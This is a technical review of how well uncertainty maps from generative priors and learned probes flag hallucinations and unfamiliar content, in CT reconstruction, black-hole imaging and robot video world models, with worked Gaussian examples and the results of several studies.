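Real image collections contain distinct kinds of image, so a single bell curve is too simple. Suppose half the training pixels come from N(−3,1) and half from N(3,1), with the same noise as before. Each kind contributes its own bell curve to the posterior, centred at (y − 3)/2 or (y + 3)/2, with variance 0.5. The probability that the pixel belongs to the upper kind is w = 1/(1 + e⁻³ʸ). The two centres are always 3 apart, so the total variance is

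0.5 + 9w(1 − w)

| Measurement y | Probability of upper kind | Posterior variance | Evidence p(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.91 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.141 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.0000007 |

The variance now depends on the measurement. It is highest at y = 0, halfway between the two kinds, where the pixel could be either. The claim about missing data requires improbable measurements to have high variance, but a measurement of 10, which is about 44,000 times less probable than a measurement of 0, gives a variance as low as that of a typical pixel.

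There is a general reason for this. When the scanner measures a pixel directly with Gaussian noise, a result related to Tweedie's formula gives

posterior variance = σ² + σ⁴ · (second derivative of log p(y))

Surprise is higher when log p(y) is lower, but the variance depends on how log p(y) curves. Between two kinds of image, log p(y) has a dip that curves upwards, which makes the variance large. If p(y) is a bell curve, log p(y) is very low far out in the tail but has the same downward curve as in the middle, so the variance is the same in both places.

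If the prior's tails instead fall off exponentially, log p(y) becomes nearly linear and the variance rises towards σ², which would be 1 here. So whether a variance map responds to strange inputs depends on the shape of the prior far from the training images, where the training data constrain it least.

### A photograph pasted into a CT scan

Zach, Kobler and Pock (2022) ran the experiment closest to these calculations in *Computed Tomography Reconstruction Using Generative Energy-Based Priors*. They trained a network R that takes a whole CT image x and outputs a single number, which is low for realistic images. The prior is proportional to exp(−R(x)). They trained R only on images, without measurements, and the resulting prior could generate natural-looking CT slices from noise.

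For the test, they overlaid the "cameraman", a standard test photograph of a man with a camera on a tripod, on a chest scan. They simulated X-rays from 20 directions, which gave fewer than half as many measurements as pixels, and sampled the posterior. Most of the cameraman had low variance and looked natural in the reconstruction. Variance was high at the tripod and at the artificial corners the overlay created. A second overlay, a grid texture, also raised the variance compared with the clean scan.

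Zach and colleagues interpret high variance as a sign of model uncertainty and suggest it could help detect disease. The bright corners and grid partly support this, and the clean scan is a useful control. But missing training data alone does not seem to make the map bright, because the man is as absent from the training data as the tripod, and not all of his figure is bright.

The pattern fits fine detail better than unfamiliarity as an explanation. In an ordinary scan reconstructed from 30 directions, the same method gave high variance around small structures such as vertebrae and blood vessels in the lung, because so few directions leave fine detail poorly determined. The tripod's legs are thin, the corners are sharp, and the grid is full of edges. Large smooth areas of the figure may resemble tissue closely enough to fit the prior. Pasting in equally thin structures that are common in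 CT scans would show how much of the extra variance comes from fine detail and how much from unfamiliarity. A smooth tumour would probably look more like the man's coat than like the tripod, which is discouraging for detecting disease.

In another test, with a simpler kind of unfamiliar image, they rotated ordinary scans, added noise and used the prior to remove it. Quality fell quickly even for small rotations, because the prior had learned how patients normally lie in the scanner. They reported image quality but not whether the variance also rose.

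### Digits left out of training

In *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025) trained a prior only on handwritten zeros, then reconstructed all ten digits from simulated CT measurements. This is a cleaner test of missing data because we know exactly which classes were held out, namely the digits one to nine.

To estimate uncertainty, they measured each digit ten times with different random viewing angles, made one reconstruction from each set of measurements, and took the spread of the ten reconstructions at every pixel. They used this spread instead of posterior variance because, they write, posterior sampling captures the uncertainty due to limited measurements but ignores a mismatch between the prior and the image.

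The one-pixel example shows why this could work where posterior variance fails. If we keep the N(0,1) prior and ignore noise, the reconstruction is A²x/(1 + A²), which is 0.5x for a scanner with A = 1 and 0.8x for one with A = 2. The two reconstructions nearly agree when the true value is 0.5 (0.25 and 0.4), but not when it is 10 (5 and 8). The prior pulls every reconstruction towards 0 by a fraction that depends on A, so the disagreement grows as the true image gets further from the prior. The posterior variances are 0.5 and 0.2 whatever the true value is.

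The results matched this reasoning. Reconstructions of zeros were more stable than those of the other digits, and the unstable digits also had larger errors. The difference was clearest with 11 viewing angles, the fewest tested, where the prior has the most influence.

This is good evidence that instability can reveal missing training data, at least for small digits. However, zeros may simply be easy to reconstruct consistently. Training another prior only on sevens and checking whether zeros become unstable would settle this. The method also needs more measurements than a single reconstruction, in this case ten sets of 11 angles, or 110 in total. Splitting an already sparse scan would leave very little data in each subset.

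Kim and Fridovich-Keil name two further limits. An ordinary image might look unfamiliar if it is noisier than the training images, and the spread would not reveal a strange feature that leaves no trace in the measurements.

### Facial features on a cat

A wrong prior can also add things to an image. In *FB-GDM*, Séguy and Rodet (2026) used a diffusion model trained on celebrity faces as the prior for reconstructing 30 blurred photographs of other things. A common method, diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), added facial features to a cat and turned the roof of a cabin into face-like patterns. Their own method, FB-GDM, didn't do this with the same prior and blurred photographs.

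The face prior alone therefore doesn't explain the hallucination. DPS has a fixed setting for how strongly the measurement steers the image, and here that setting was too weak to override the prior. FB-GDM instead uses the measurement to estimate the balance between the two at each step. Under a stronger blur, DPS also hallucinated on images like those the prior was trained on, replacing people's faces with different ones.

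Séguy and Rodet show only reconstructions, with no variance map, so the cat example gives no evidence about uncertainty. A variance map would have been dark around the eyes if every sample had given the cat similar eyes, and bright if the faces had varied.

FB-GDM does calculate variances internally, and they illustrate how a measurement can affect uncertainty without locating the problem. At each step, the variance of pixel i is

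1/(γ_b (AᵀA)ᵢᵢ + γ_r)

where γ_b is the estimated precision of the measurement and γ_r is the estimated precision of the network's current guess. Precision is the inverse of variance. When the measurement pulls the image far from the network's guess, γ_r falls and the variance rises, so a cat could raise it. But γ_b and γ_r are each one number for the whole image, and for this kind of blur (AᵀA)ᵢᵢ is the same at every pixel. The cat's eyes would get exactly the same variance as the background. These are variances at intermediate steps, so the spread of finished images could still differ from pixel to pixel.

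### Samplers that draw from the wrong distribution

So far the calculations have assumed that the software draws correctly from the posterior. Diffusion models make this difficult. They build an image by following the score, which is the direction in which the log probability increases fastest. The score for the posterior is a sum:

posterior score = prior score + measurement score

The trained network supplies the prior score. Calculating the measurement score partway through sampling requires averaging over every clean image that the current noisy image could become, which takes too much computation. DPS replaces all those clean images with their mean, while other methods use a Gaussian centered on that mean.

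Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, measured the samplers' error on simple priors for which they could calculate the correct posterior. They also showed how to approximate it for harder cases by using N example images as the prior. The intractable average then becomes a sum over N terms, and the posterior can be written down at every noise level.

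In Burns and Fridovich-Keil's examples, the measurement was informative enough to leave a posterior with one peak. The bell-curve methods still produced some samples near other peaks of the prior, which the measurement had ruled out. This happened even with the exact prior score, so poor training can't be the reason. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute it to an overestimated spread partway through sampling. DPS gave the measurement too much or too little weight depending on its setting, which could make the spread wrong and the samples inconsistent with either the measurement or the prior.

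A few stray samples can greatly inflate the values in a variance map. In the two-kind example, a measurement of 3 should give a variance of 0.50. If 5% of the samples wrongly came from the N(−3,1) group, the variance would be about 2.2, and a typical pixel would look nearly as uncertain as one halfway between the kinds. Sampling errors can just as easily make the variance too small. For a measurement of 0, a sampler that found only one of the two peaks would give a variance of 0.5 instead of 2.75.

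A bright region in the map may therefore come from the sampler, even when both the prior and the image are ordinary. A general fix is unlikely. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) cites proofs that exact posterior sampling can be computationally intractable even when the measurement is linear and the prior is easy to sample from. These proofs rest on standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. They concern the worst case, so particular imaging problems may still be manageable.

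### Exact variance maps that rank errors backwards

If an image has only had noise added, we can calculate the posterior variance without sampling. The variance at a pixel is proportional to how much the network's clean estimate of that pixel changes when the noisy pixel changes. Ribas and Oliveras Tous (2026), in *Is Your Uncertainty Map Wrong, or Is Its Target?*, calculated this quantity exactly for six diffusion models. A 64 × 64 colour image required 12,288 derivative calculations, one for each colour value in the image.

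The tests covered 14 combinations of model and image set, with 100 images for each. In four combinations, the exact variance tended to be slightly lower where the error was higher, with correlations as low as −0.13. The standard approximation, which needs less computation, agreed closely with the exact map in every combination, so a better approximation would have produced the same negative correlations in those four.

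All four cases involved real images. On images the models had generated themselves, the correlation was positive for five models and close to zero for the sixth. Testing a model on its own output therefore makes its map look better than it is, probably because those images necessarily fit the learned prior.

Unfamiliar content doesn't explain the backwards ranking either. One model had a correlation of −0.131 on photographs from its own training domain and −0.132 on photographs from another collection. But both collections show everyday scenes, so the second is much less unfamiliar to the model than a cat is to a face model. The correlations compare pixels within one image, so they don't measure whether an unfamiliar image has more variance overall.

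For one model, up to 5.7% of the exact "variances" were negative, which is impossible for any real distribution. The learned network therefore doesn't correspond exactly to any prior, and the formula for its variance holds only approximately. Ribas and Oliveras Tous set the negative values to zero. They also note that the backwards ranking is specific to this formula. Maps made from the spread of many finished samples estimate a different quantity and don't necessarily have the same problem.

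### Details that leave no trace in the measurement

Even a perfect sampler can't recover what the scanner doesn't record. Suppose a true image x and a reconstruction x + d, with a false detail d, both match the measurement to within a noise level ε. Then Ax and A(x + d) are each within ε of y, so they differ by at most 2ε:

‖Ad‖ ≤ 2ε

A method whose output matches its measurements can therefore only add false details that the instrument barely detects. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves this and extends it to nonlinear instruments. The result doesn't apply to the cat example, because the measurement didn't support the facial features that DPS added. Blurring that reconstruction again and comparing it with the input might have exposed the error.

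Their theory also explains when a dark map is dangerous. Let D be the largest distance between any two realistic images that could have produced y. If a method's reconstructions all match y but are all less than D/2 apart, they must be far from at least one image that could be the truth. For a patient whose true image is that one, the method hallucinates with low variance. Iagaru and colleagues warn that unreliable variance scores can make hallucinations look like confident findings.

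Comparing the spread of the samples with D would in principle reveal this overconfidence, but researchers estimate D from a finite collection of images, so their estimate can only be too low. If the collection contains no tumours, the estimate leaves out realistic images with tumours, which the comparison needs to include.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the prior, and their correlation is 0.95. The scanner records only the first pixel, without noise. The posterior variance of the second pixel is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so its standard deviation is about 0.31. Now suppose the patient has a lesion that changes the second pixel to 3 and leaves the first at 0. The measurement is 0, its most probable value under the prior, and the second pixel is reconstructed as 0. The error is almost ten posterior standard deviations, but the variance is low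 and the evidence is high, so only another measurement could reveal the lesion.

### Using the evidence to test a prior

When an unfamiliar object does affect the measurement, the evidence is a more direct test than the variance. Calculating it means averaging p(y | x) over every image the prior allows, which is infeasible for a diffusion model. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *Sample-efficient evidence estimation of score based priors for model selection*, estimate it from the identity

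log p(y) = (average of log p(y | x) over the posterior) − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. In the one-pixel example, a measurement of 0 gives −1.17 − 0.10 = −1.27, and a measurement of 10 gives −13.67 − 12.60 = −26.27. About half of the drop comes from a poor fit to the measurement, and half from how far the measurement moves the posterior from the prior. When the noise is low and the reconstructions fit well, the first term hardly changes, so the KL term accounts for most of the change in the total.

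The DiME estimator calculates the KL term from the intermediate images that the sampler produces, and about 20 posterior samples are enough. It was tested with ten diffusion models, each trained on one handwritten digit. Given a single noisy, indirect measurement of a digit, DiME consistently chose the model trained on that digit. This is close to the reverse of the test with zeros. DiME identifies which training set covers the image, without using the posterior variance.

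The highest evidence only identifies the best of the priors tested, though, and all of them might be bad. For real telescope data on the black hole M87*, DiME estimated higher evidence for a prior trained on physical simulations than for four others, including one trained on faces and one on handwritten zeros. Beating those two is weak evidence that a prior is good. Wang and Bouman therefore also compared the evidence for the real data with the evidence for simulated black holes from the same prior, and found that it was within the normal range.

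The evidence is one number for the whole image, so it can't show where the unfamiliar part is. Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026) turn the KL term into a map in *KLIP*. Using the same kind of Gaussian example, they show that the divergence grows with y². With the variances used here, it is y²/8 + 0.10, which is 0.10 at y = 0 and 12.6 at y = 10. To make the map, they divide the image into blocks and add up how strongly the measurement pushes each block away from what the prior alone would have generated.

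A prior trained on abdominal CT scans of healthy potential liver donors was used to reconstruct, from 24 viewing angles, scans with realistic synthetic tumours. The divergence maps could locate the tumours. In a related test with small artificial stars, the divergence for the whole image didn't separate altered scans from normal ones, because the star occupied too little of the image. The divergence for individual blocks separated them much better, and summing it over only part of the noise-removal process improved the separation further.

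A bright block in such a map is better evidence of unfamiliar content than high variance, since the map directly measures conflict with the prior. But a block can be bright for other reasons. In the one-pixel example, reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 raises the divergence at y = 0 from 0.10 to 1.8, although nothing about the pixel is unusual. A precise measurement always moves the posterior away from the prior, so one should compare a block with similar blocks in ordinary scans. The tumours were also synthetic and pasted into otherwise normal scans, which makes bright blocks easier to attribute to missing data but makes the scans less like those of real patients.

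A related method compares whole collections of images. In *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025) estimate the divergence between two image distributions from incomplete measurements. For human faces, the estimated divergence was smaller for a model trained on faces in artworks than for models trained on animal faces or microscope images. Adapting a mismatched prior to the measurements reduced the divergence and improved the reconstructions. However, the estimate needs a diffusion model for each distribution, so it can't detect a new kind of object for which nobody has trained a model.

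### Widening the prior

If the prior may be wrong, the calculation can include that possibility. In the one-pixel example, suppose the right prior is equally likely to be N(0,1) or the much wider N(0,100). At y = 0, the narrow prior becomes about seven times as probable as the wide one, and the combined posterior variance is 0.56. At y = 10, the wide prior becomes about six billion times as probable as the narrow one, and the variance is 0.99. The estimate at y = 10 also moves from 5, under the narrow prior alone, to 9.9, close to the measurement. The more unusual measurement now gets the higher variance because the model includes an alternative to the narrow prior.

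For images, the difficulty is choosing the alternative. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, let a scientist propose something that the prior may lack. They train a diffusion model on images with different amounts of it, from none (a = 0) to the maximum (a = 1), and use the evidence to infer how much the measurement supports:

p(a | y) ∝ p(a) · p(y | a)

This method is called PIVOT. One test used seismic imaging, which reconstructs underground structure from the travel times of earthquake waves. The original prior contained only flat layers, and the proposed addition was an elliptical body like a magma chamber. PIVOT found chambers when they were present, estimated their strength accurately and added none to layered ground. This comes close to the experiment that the brain and stent studies lacked, since it adds the missing kind of object to the training data and checks whether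 the model then explains the measurement better. But PIVOT tracks evidence instead of variance, so the test doesn't show whether a bright region in an uncertainty map would have faded.

PIVOT can also give the wrong explanation. When the ground contained curved layers and faults instead of chambers, PIVOT detected a mismatch and added chamber-like features where they happened to fit. The result suggests that the prior was missing something, but not that it was missing a chamber.

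On the M87* data, Wang and Bouman tested for an extra compact patch of light near the ring. They inferred more light in this patch than for 89% to 97% of 64 simulated black holes, depending on the day of observation. The patch always appeared to the southwest and could be part of a jet. This result is compatible with DiME's finding that the same data were within the normal range, because a test aimed at one feature can detect a discrepancy too small to stand out in a general test.

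They also tested whether the ring was more elliptical than the simulations allow. Here even ordinary simulated black holes often produced a broad range of answers, because the telescopes' measurements are not very sensitive to ellipticity. The values for M87* were unremarkable, and the test could neither support nor rule out extra ellipticity.

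## A robot video model trained to predict where it will be wrong

Another way to estimate uncertainty, besides using a prior or the spread of many outputs, is to train a network to predict where a generator's output will be wrong. Mei, Yin and colleagues did this for video in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (December 2025), using a method called C3. Their video model predicts what a robot's camera will see. A second network, called a probe, predicts the chance that each small part of the video is accurate.

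The video model takes a camera image and a list of the robot's movements and generates the frames that should follow. Researchers call this a world model. Engineers would like to use world models to test a robot's control program without running the robot, but a hallucinated object in the gripper could make a failed grasp look like a success. Mei and colleagues chose a probe mainly because video models often have billions of weights, so ensembles take a lot of compute.

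### How the probe learns

The video model is a diffusion model that works on compressed video. An encoder turns each frame into a small grid with several numbers at each position, the diffusion model generates the grids of future frames, and a decoder turns them back into pictures. The probe reads the values inside the diffusion model's second-to-last layer, along with the robot's movement and the current noise level. For each number in the grid, it outputs a confidence q between 0 and 1. One training step works like this:

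1. Compress a recorded robot video and add noise to it.
2. Have the video model predict how to remove the noise.
3. Measure the error of that prediction at every point of the grid.
4. Label a point 1 if its error is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise.
5. Adjust the probe to bring its confidences closer to the labels.

Training the probe does not change the video model, which learns separately. Generating a complete video at every training step would take too long, so the probe learns from errors in single denoising steps. Mei and colleagues then tested the probe on finished videos.

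The probe makes a yes-or-no prediction, so, unlike a variance head, it doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution of errors. But both have to extrapolate to new kinds of objects.

Mei and colleagues built three versions. The first uses one fixed threshold. The second takes the threshold as an extra input, so the user can choose how strict to be. The third sorts errors into ranges and predicts the probability of each range.

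### The Brier score

The fixed-threshold version learns by minimising the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is the label. Suppose a point is accurate with probability p. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest when q = p. If p is 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while 0.5 gives 0.25 and 1 gives 0.30.

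Other scores can reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the score is the absolute difference |q − y|, where lower is better. A confidence of 0.7 would have an expected score of 0.42, but a confidence of 1 would score 0.30, so the probe would learn to output 1. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is cross-entropy, which Mei and colleagues use in the other versions. Swapping one for the other made almost no difference to calibration.

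Nobody knows p for a single point, so training instead pushes q towards the share of accurate points among all those the probe can't distinguish. If training finds the best solution, the probe is calibrated on data like the training data.

Calibration alone doesn't make a map useful, though. If 90% of all points are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its map is uniform. Its Brier score is 0.09. A better probe might give 0.98 to four fifths of the points and 0.58 to the rest, with both figures matching the groups' actual accuracy. Its Brier score would be 0.064, and lower is better, so the score also rewards separating accurate points from inaccurate ones.

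### From confidence to colour

The probe's confidences form a compressed grid like the video's, but decoding them directly would produce a meaningless picture. Mei and colleagues therefore run plain red, green and blue frames through the encoder, mix the encoded frames according to the confidence at each point, and decode the mixture. Blue marks confidence that the video is right, green marks confidence that it is wrong, and red marks uncertainty.

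Red therefore marks confidence near the middle of the scale, and what falls there depends on the threshold. In this invented example, errors in the background are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and errors on the moving arm between 0.2 and 0.8:

| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.5 (red) | 1 (blue) |
| Moving arm | 0 (green) | 0.5 (red) |

The real maps change in the same way. At the higher thresholds that Mei and colleagues normally use, the background is blue and the robot's motion is red. At a stricter threshold, the background turns red and the motion turns green. The training data is the same in both cases, so a red region can't be evidence of missing data unless one also knows the threshold and what the map looks like in ordinary scenes.

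Other video maps are designed to show something different. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (2026) uses a predicted variance to determine which parts of a video need random sampling. Its map is meant to be bright where several futures are possible, such as where a moving object uncovers part of the background.

### Calibration and correlation with error

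Mei and colleagues trained the model on Bridge, a collection of real robot recordings from 24 environments, and tested it on 110 held-out recordings. To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into 20 bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its share of accurate points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of points in each bin. On DROID, a more varied robot dataset, this error was 0.073, and the largest gap in any bin was 0.174. Calibration on Bridge was similarly good, though the probe was slightly underconfident in the middle of the range.

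The scoring rule doesn't guarantee such results in practice. The calibration error rose to about 0.33 when Mei and colleagues generated the confidence maps using diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level.

The link between confidence and the size of the error was much weaker than the calibration suggests. A useful map needs a negative correlation, with lower confidence where the error is larger:

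| Version | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Bridge | −0.373 |
| Adjustable threshold | Bridge | −0.172 |
| Adjustable threshold | DROID | −0.149 |
| Error ranges, limited to 0.2 | Bridge | −0.130 |

The last version originally had a positive correlation, so it tended to be more confident where the video was worse. Mei and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples with large errors. The correlation became negative when they capped the ranges at 0.2.

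Squaring a correlation shows roughly how much of the variation it accounts for, which is 14% for −0.373 and 3% for −0.172. All four correlations are statistically significant at the 99% level, but a video has so many points that even a tiny correlation can be significant.

The correlations may understate how well the map finds serious mistakes. Most points have very small errors, and ranking nearly perfect pieces of background against each other is difficult and pointless. A better test would measure whether low confidence picks out the largest errors, but the study doesn't report one. It gives only examples, such as a carrot that appears from nowhere in the gripper and is red on the map.

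In a 2026 revision, Mei and colleagues compared the probe with a simpler method, measuring the spread of several videos generated from the same input. The spread tracked the error slightly better, with a correlation of 0.42 against −0.36 for the probe's confidence, so the probe's advantage is speed. However, when *CaliBench* (2026) tested six video models on nine random processes, it found that they put too much probability on a few outcomes, which would make the spread too small.

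*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing test, using a similar probe on another robot video model. Across patches, predicted risk correlated with actual error at 0.54, and the AUROC for detecting the worst 5% of patches was 0.761. But the area shared by the riskiest 5% on the map and the true worst 5%, divided by the total area the two covered, was 0.13. For two regions of equal size, this means that about 23% of the marked patches were among the worst. The map shows roughly which areas are risky, but it would mislead a viewer about most of the individual patches marked.

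Liu and colleagues then collected more training data for the tasks with the highest predicted risk. The retrained model did better on all nine measures than one trained on randomly chosen data. This result is less impressive because the model trained on random data did worse on six of the nine measures than an earlier model trained on slightly fewer recordings.

### Fifty recordings of unfamiliar scenes

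To test the probe on things absent from its training data, Mei and colleagues set up a robot in a toy kitchen like those in Bridge and changed one aspect at a time. They made ten recordings for each of five changes:

- new objects in the background, such as computer accessories and sports equipment
- different lighting
- more clutter
- new objects to grasp, or familiar ones in new positions
- a towel, soft toy or other light object attached to the gripper

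In one recording, a skeleton stood in the background. Uncertainty rose as the robot approached it, so the map marked uncertainty about the interaction, not just the presence of a new object. As with the stents, the model could copy the unfamiliar object from its input, in this case the first frame, but it had to predict what would happen when the robot's arm reached it.

The lighting test is more informative about the learned prior. Under extreme lighting, the video model gradually recoloured the scene to look more like its training videos, and the recoloured areas were red on the map. The map therefore marked where the learned prior had overridden the camera's input. Someone who had never seen the training data could have guessed its lighting from the generated video, but the map would only have shown them where to look.

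The result with the altered gripper is harder to interpret. The map was red around the towel attached to the gripper, but it is also red around the gripper in ordinary scenes, because contact and motion are difficult to predict even with plenty of training data. Repeating the same movements without the towel would show how much uncertainty the towel added.

The study describes these tests as detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence that the map finds unfamiliar content is a handful of videos judged by eye. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a detection score, how often uncertainty was higher in the 50 recordings than in ordinary ones, or how well the red areas matched the new objects.

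For the unfamiliar scenes, Mei and colleagues measured only calibration, which they say was just slightly worse than in ordinary scenes. They give a calibration error of 0.10 and a largest gap of 0.17, but it is unclear whether these figures are for the unfamiliar scenes or the ordinary ones.

Good overall calibration could also hide a failure on the new object. Suppose the object covers 3% of the video, and the probe gives it a confidence of 0.9, but only 30% of the object's points are accurate. If the probe is perfectly calibrated everywhere else, the total calibration error is 0.03 × 0.6, or 0.018, which would look excellent. Measuring calibration on new objects alone would avoid this problem.

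Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, but they report that the estimates stayed calibrated in the unfamiliar scenes. This is encouraging for similar kitchens with the same robot, though 50 recordings from one setup can't establish calibration for new objects in general.

### Why a probe might react to novelty, and why it need not

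A probe learns which of the video model's internal features accompany errors, without labels marking which inputs are unfamiliar. Novelty therefore affects its output only through those features. Some of them may accompany errors on both familiar and new objects. If the model's features show a certain pattern whenever it can't predict how a surface will behave, a new object could produce the same pattern, and the probe would correctly lower its confidence.

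But the probe may have learned a narrower rule, such as treating moving things as risky and still things as safe. This works well in a kitchen where only the arm and the things it touches move. The probe would flag a towel on the gripper whether or not towels were in the training data, but it would miss a stationary, unfamiliar object that the video model slowly turns into something else. Either the narrower rule or the broader one could give good calibration on ordinary test videos, so those tests can't show which one the probe learned.

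Research on language models suggests that the worry is realistic. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were right, and scored them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For short answers, a probe on the middle layer of one model scored 0.63 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, 0.46 when it was trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when it was trained on a single dataset from a different task. Using the probability that the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 and needed no training.

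Stacey and colleagues also found a likely reason. New probes trained on the unfamiliar datasets worked well, so the internal features still contained information about errors, but the relationship between the features and the errors had changed and the old probes no longer matched it. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that raw internal features were hard to outperform on familiar data, while compressed ones held up better on unfamiliar data. Video models may behave differently, but Mei and colleagues' probe also reads raw features, and nobody has yet run a comparable series of tests on it.

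A network can also learn to spot bad predictions without examples of past errors, by learning what normally happens next. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network only on real sequences from two simple navigation environments. It measures how far a predicted next state is from the states that could really follow the current one. It separated bad predictions from good ones with an AUROC of 0.80 in one environment and 0.69 in the other. Both environments were familiar to the world model, so this doesn't test missing data either. A network like this could also flag predictions as bad in any unfamiliar scene, even when they are correct.

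### Adding the missing tasks to the training data

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) ran an experiment that the medical studies did not. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks, from robot manipulation to arcade games. They measured a warning signal on ten tasks that were not in its training data, then added recordings of those tasks and measured the signal again.

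The signal measures how much the compressed version of a predicted frame changes when it is decoded into a picture and encoded again. The change is large if the frame contains something that the encoder and decoder can't represent. Motion alone also raises the signal, so the change is divided by how much the scene normally moves.

The signal was 3.77 on the ten unseen tasks and 1.13 on ten tasks from the training set. Hansen and Wang then trained the model further on 50 human-played recordings of each of the 20 tasks. The signal fell to 1.00 on the new tasks and 1.04 on the old ones. Because the signal barely changed on the old tasks, extra training in general can't explain the large drop on the new ones. This is good evidence that missing data caused the high signal.

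The experiment also shows that the model's main gap was in what the new tasks looked like, with a much smaller gap in how things moved in them. Training on recordings in which the robot or player did nothing was enough to lower the signal to 1.49. But when Hansen and Wang retrained only the part of the model that predicts movement and left the encoder and decoder unchanged, the signal stayed at about 4.2. They also describe a maze whose layout was not in the training data, where the reconstruction can show the player and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training.

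This signal is a single number for a predicted frame, so it doesn't show which pixels are unfamiliar. Hansen and Wang also tested the variance between videos generated from different random noise, which is closer to an ordinary uncertainty estimate. They don't report whether this variance decreased on the new tasks after the extra training.

They conclude that hallucination depends mainly on data coverage, but the evidence for this is weaker among the 200 familiar tasks. There, the number of training frames for a task predicted hallucination poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.60 for two kinds of failure. The amount of motion in the scene predicted the same failures with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.80, close to those of their three signals (0.92 to 0.94 and 0.87 to 0.89).

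Some of motion's success comes from how the first kind of failure is defined. A video fails if it is no more accurate than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. The signals share this advantage because they divide by motion. Frame counts are also a crude measure of coverage, since a model learns little from a thousand nearly identical frames. In maps of four tasks, the signal was highest in places rarely visited in the training recordings, which fits the coverage explanation better than the frame counts do.

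## Experiments that remove or reduce training data on purpose

Unlike Hansen and Wang's experiment, most of the medical experiments did not compare models trained with and without the missing object. A cyst or a stent also differed from ordinary tissue in brightness or came with unusual anatomy, and either could have raised the uncertainty.

An experimenter who controls the training set can rule out these explanations by training one model on images that include some kind of object and another on images that don't, then giving both the same test image. The object's brightness, its texture and the scanner are the same for both models, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between the two maps.

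The experiment also needs a comparison with objects that stayed in the training data, because retraining a network shifts its uncertainty a little everywhere. Suppose that leaving out pedestrians raises the uncertainty on pedestrians from 0.10 to 0.16, and on roads from 0.050 to 0.055. Uncertainty then rises by 60% on pedestrians and 10% on roads, so a factor of about 1.6/1.1, or 1.45, is specific to the missing class.

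Few researchers have removed a whole kind of object from the training data. More often, they shrink the entire training set. Tanno and colleagues did this with images of healthy brains, as did Reinhold and colleagues. Shrinking the set tests whether uncertainty responds to the amount of data, not whether it marks a kind of object that was absent from training.

### Fractions of a dataset and photographs from elsewhere

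Kendall and Gal shrank the training set in 2017 and also tested on foreign photographs. One network estimated distances and trained on Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs. Another labelled every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on, and trained on a dataset called CamVid. Each trained on a quarter, half or all of its dataset. The foreign photographs were indoor scenes from a third dataset, NYUv2. The table gives the average uncertainty per pixel:

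| Training data | Test photographs | Distance, aleatoric | Distance, epistemic | Labels, aleatoric | Labels, epistemic (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Same dataset | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Same dataset | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Same dataset | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor scenes | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Indoor scenes | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

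The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column. On photographs from the same dataset, epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, and aleatoric uncertainty showed no trend. Both results match the theory.

The indoor results fit the theory less well. Epistemic uncertainty was higher for both networks, as expected. But the labelling network's aleatoric uncertainty also more than doubled, and in theory it should not depend on how familiar a scene is.

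The distance network's epistemic uncertainty on indoor scenes fell from 15.0 to 4.87 when it trained on the whole outdoor dataset instead of a quarter of it, even though the added data included no indoor photographs. The same problem could occur with the brain scans, where training on more healthy data could lower the mapped uncertainty on a cyst that the network had still never seen. This didn't happen with the labelling network, so the effect isn't universal.

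The uncertainty values also aren't comparable across models. Indoor scenes, which were unfamiliar, scored 4.87 with the fully trained distance network, while familiar outdoor scenes scored 7.73 with the network trained on a quarter of the data. A cutoff low enough to flag the indoor scenes with the first network would also flag the average outdoor scene with the second.

In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) object that the test compares average scores between datasets but doesn't measure how well uncertainty separates familiar from foreign images. A few foreign images with very high scores can raise the average even when most score no higher than familiar ones. The foreign photographs also differed from the familiar ones in several ways at once, including camera, lighting and content, so only the half of the test that reduced the training data isolates a cause.

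### A street-scene network that never learned pedestrians

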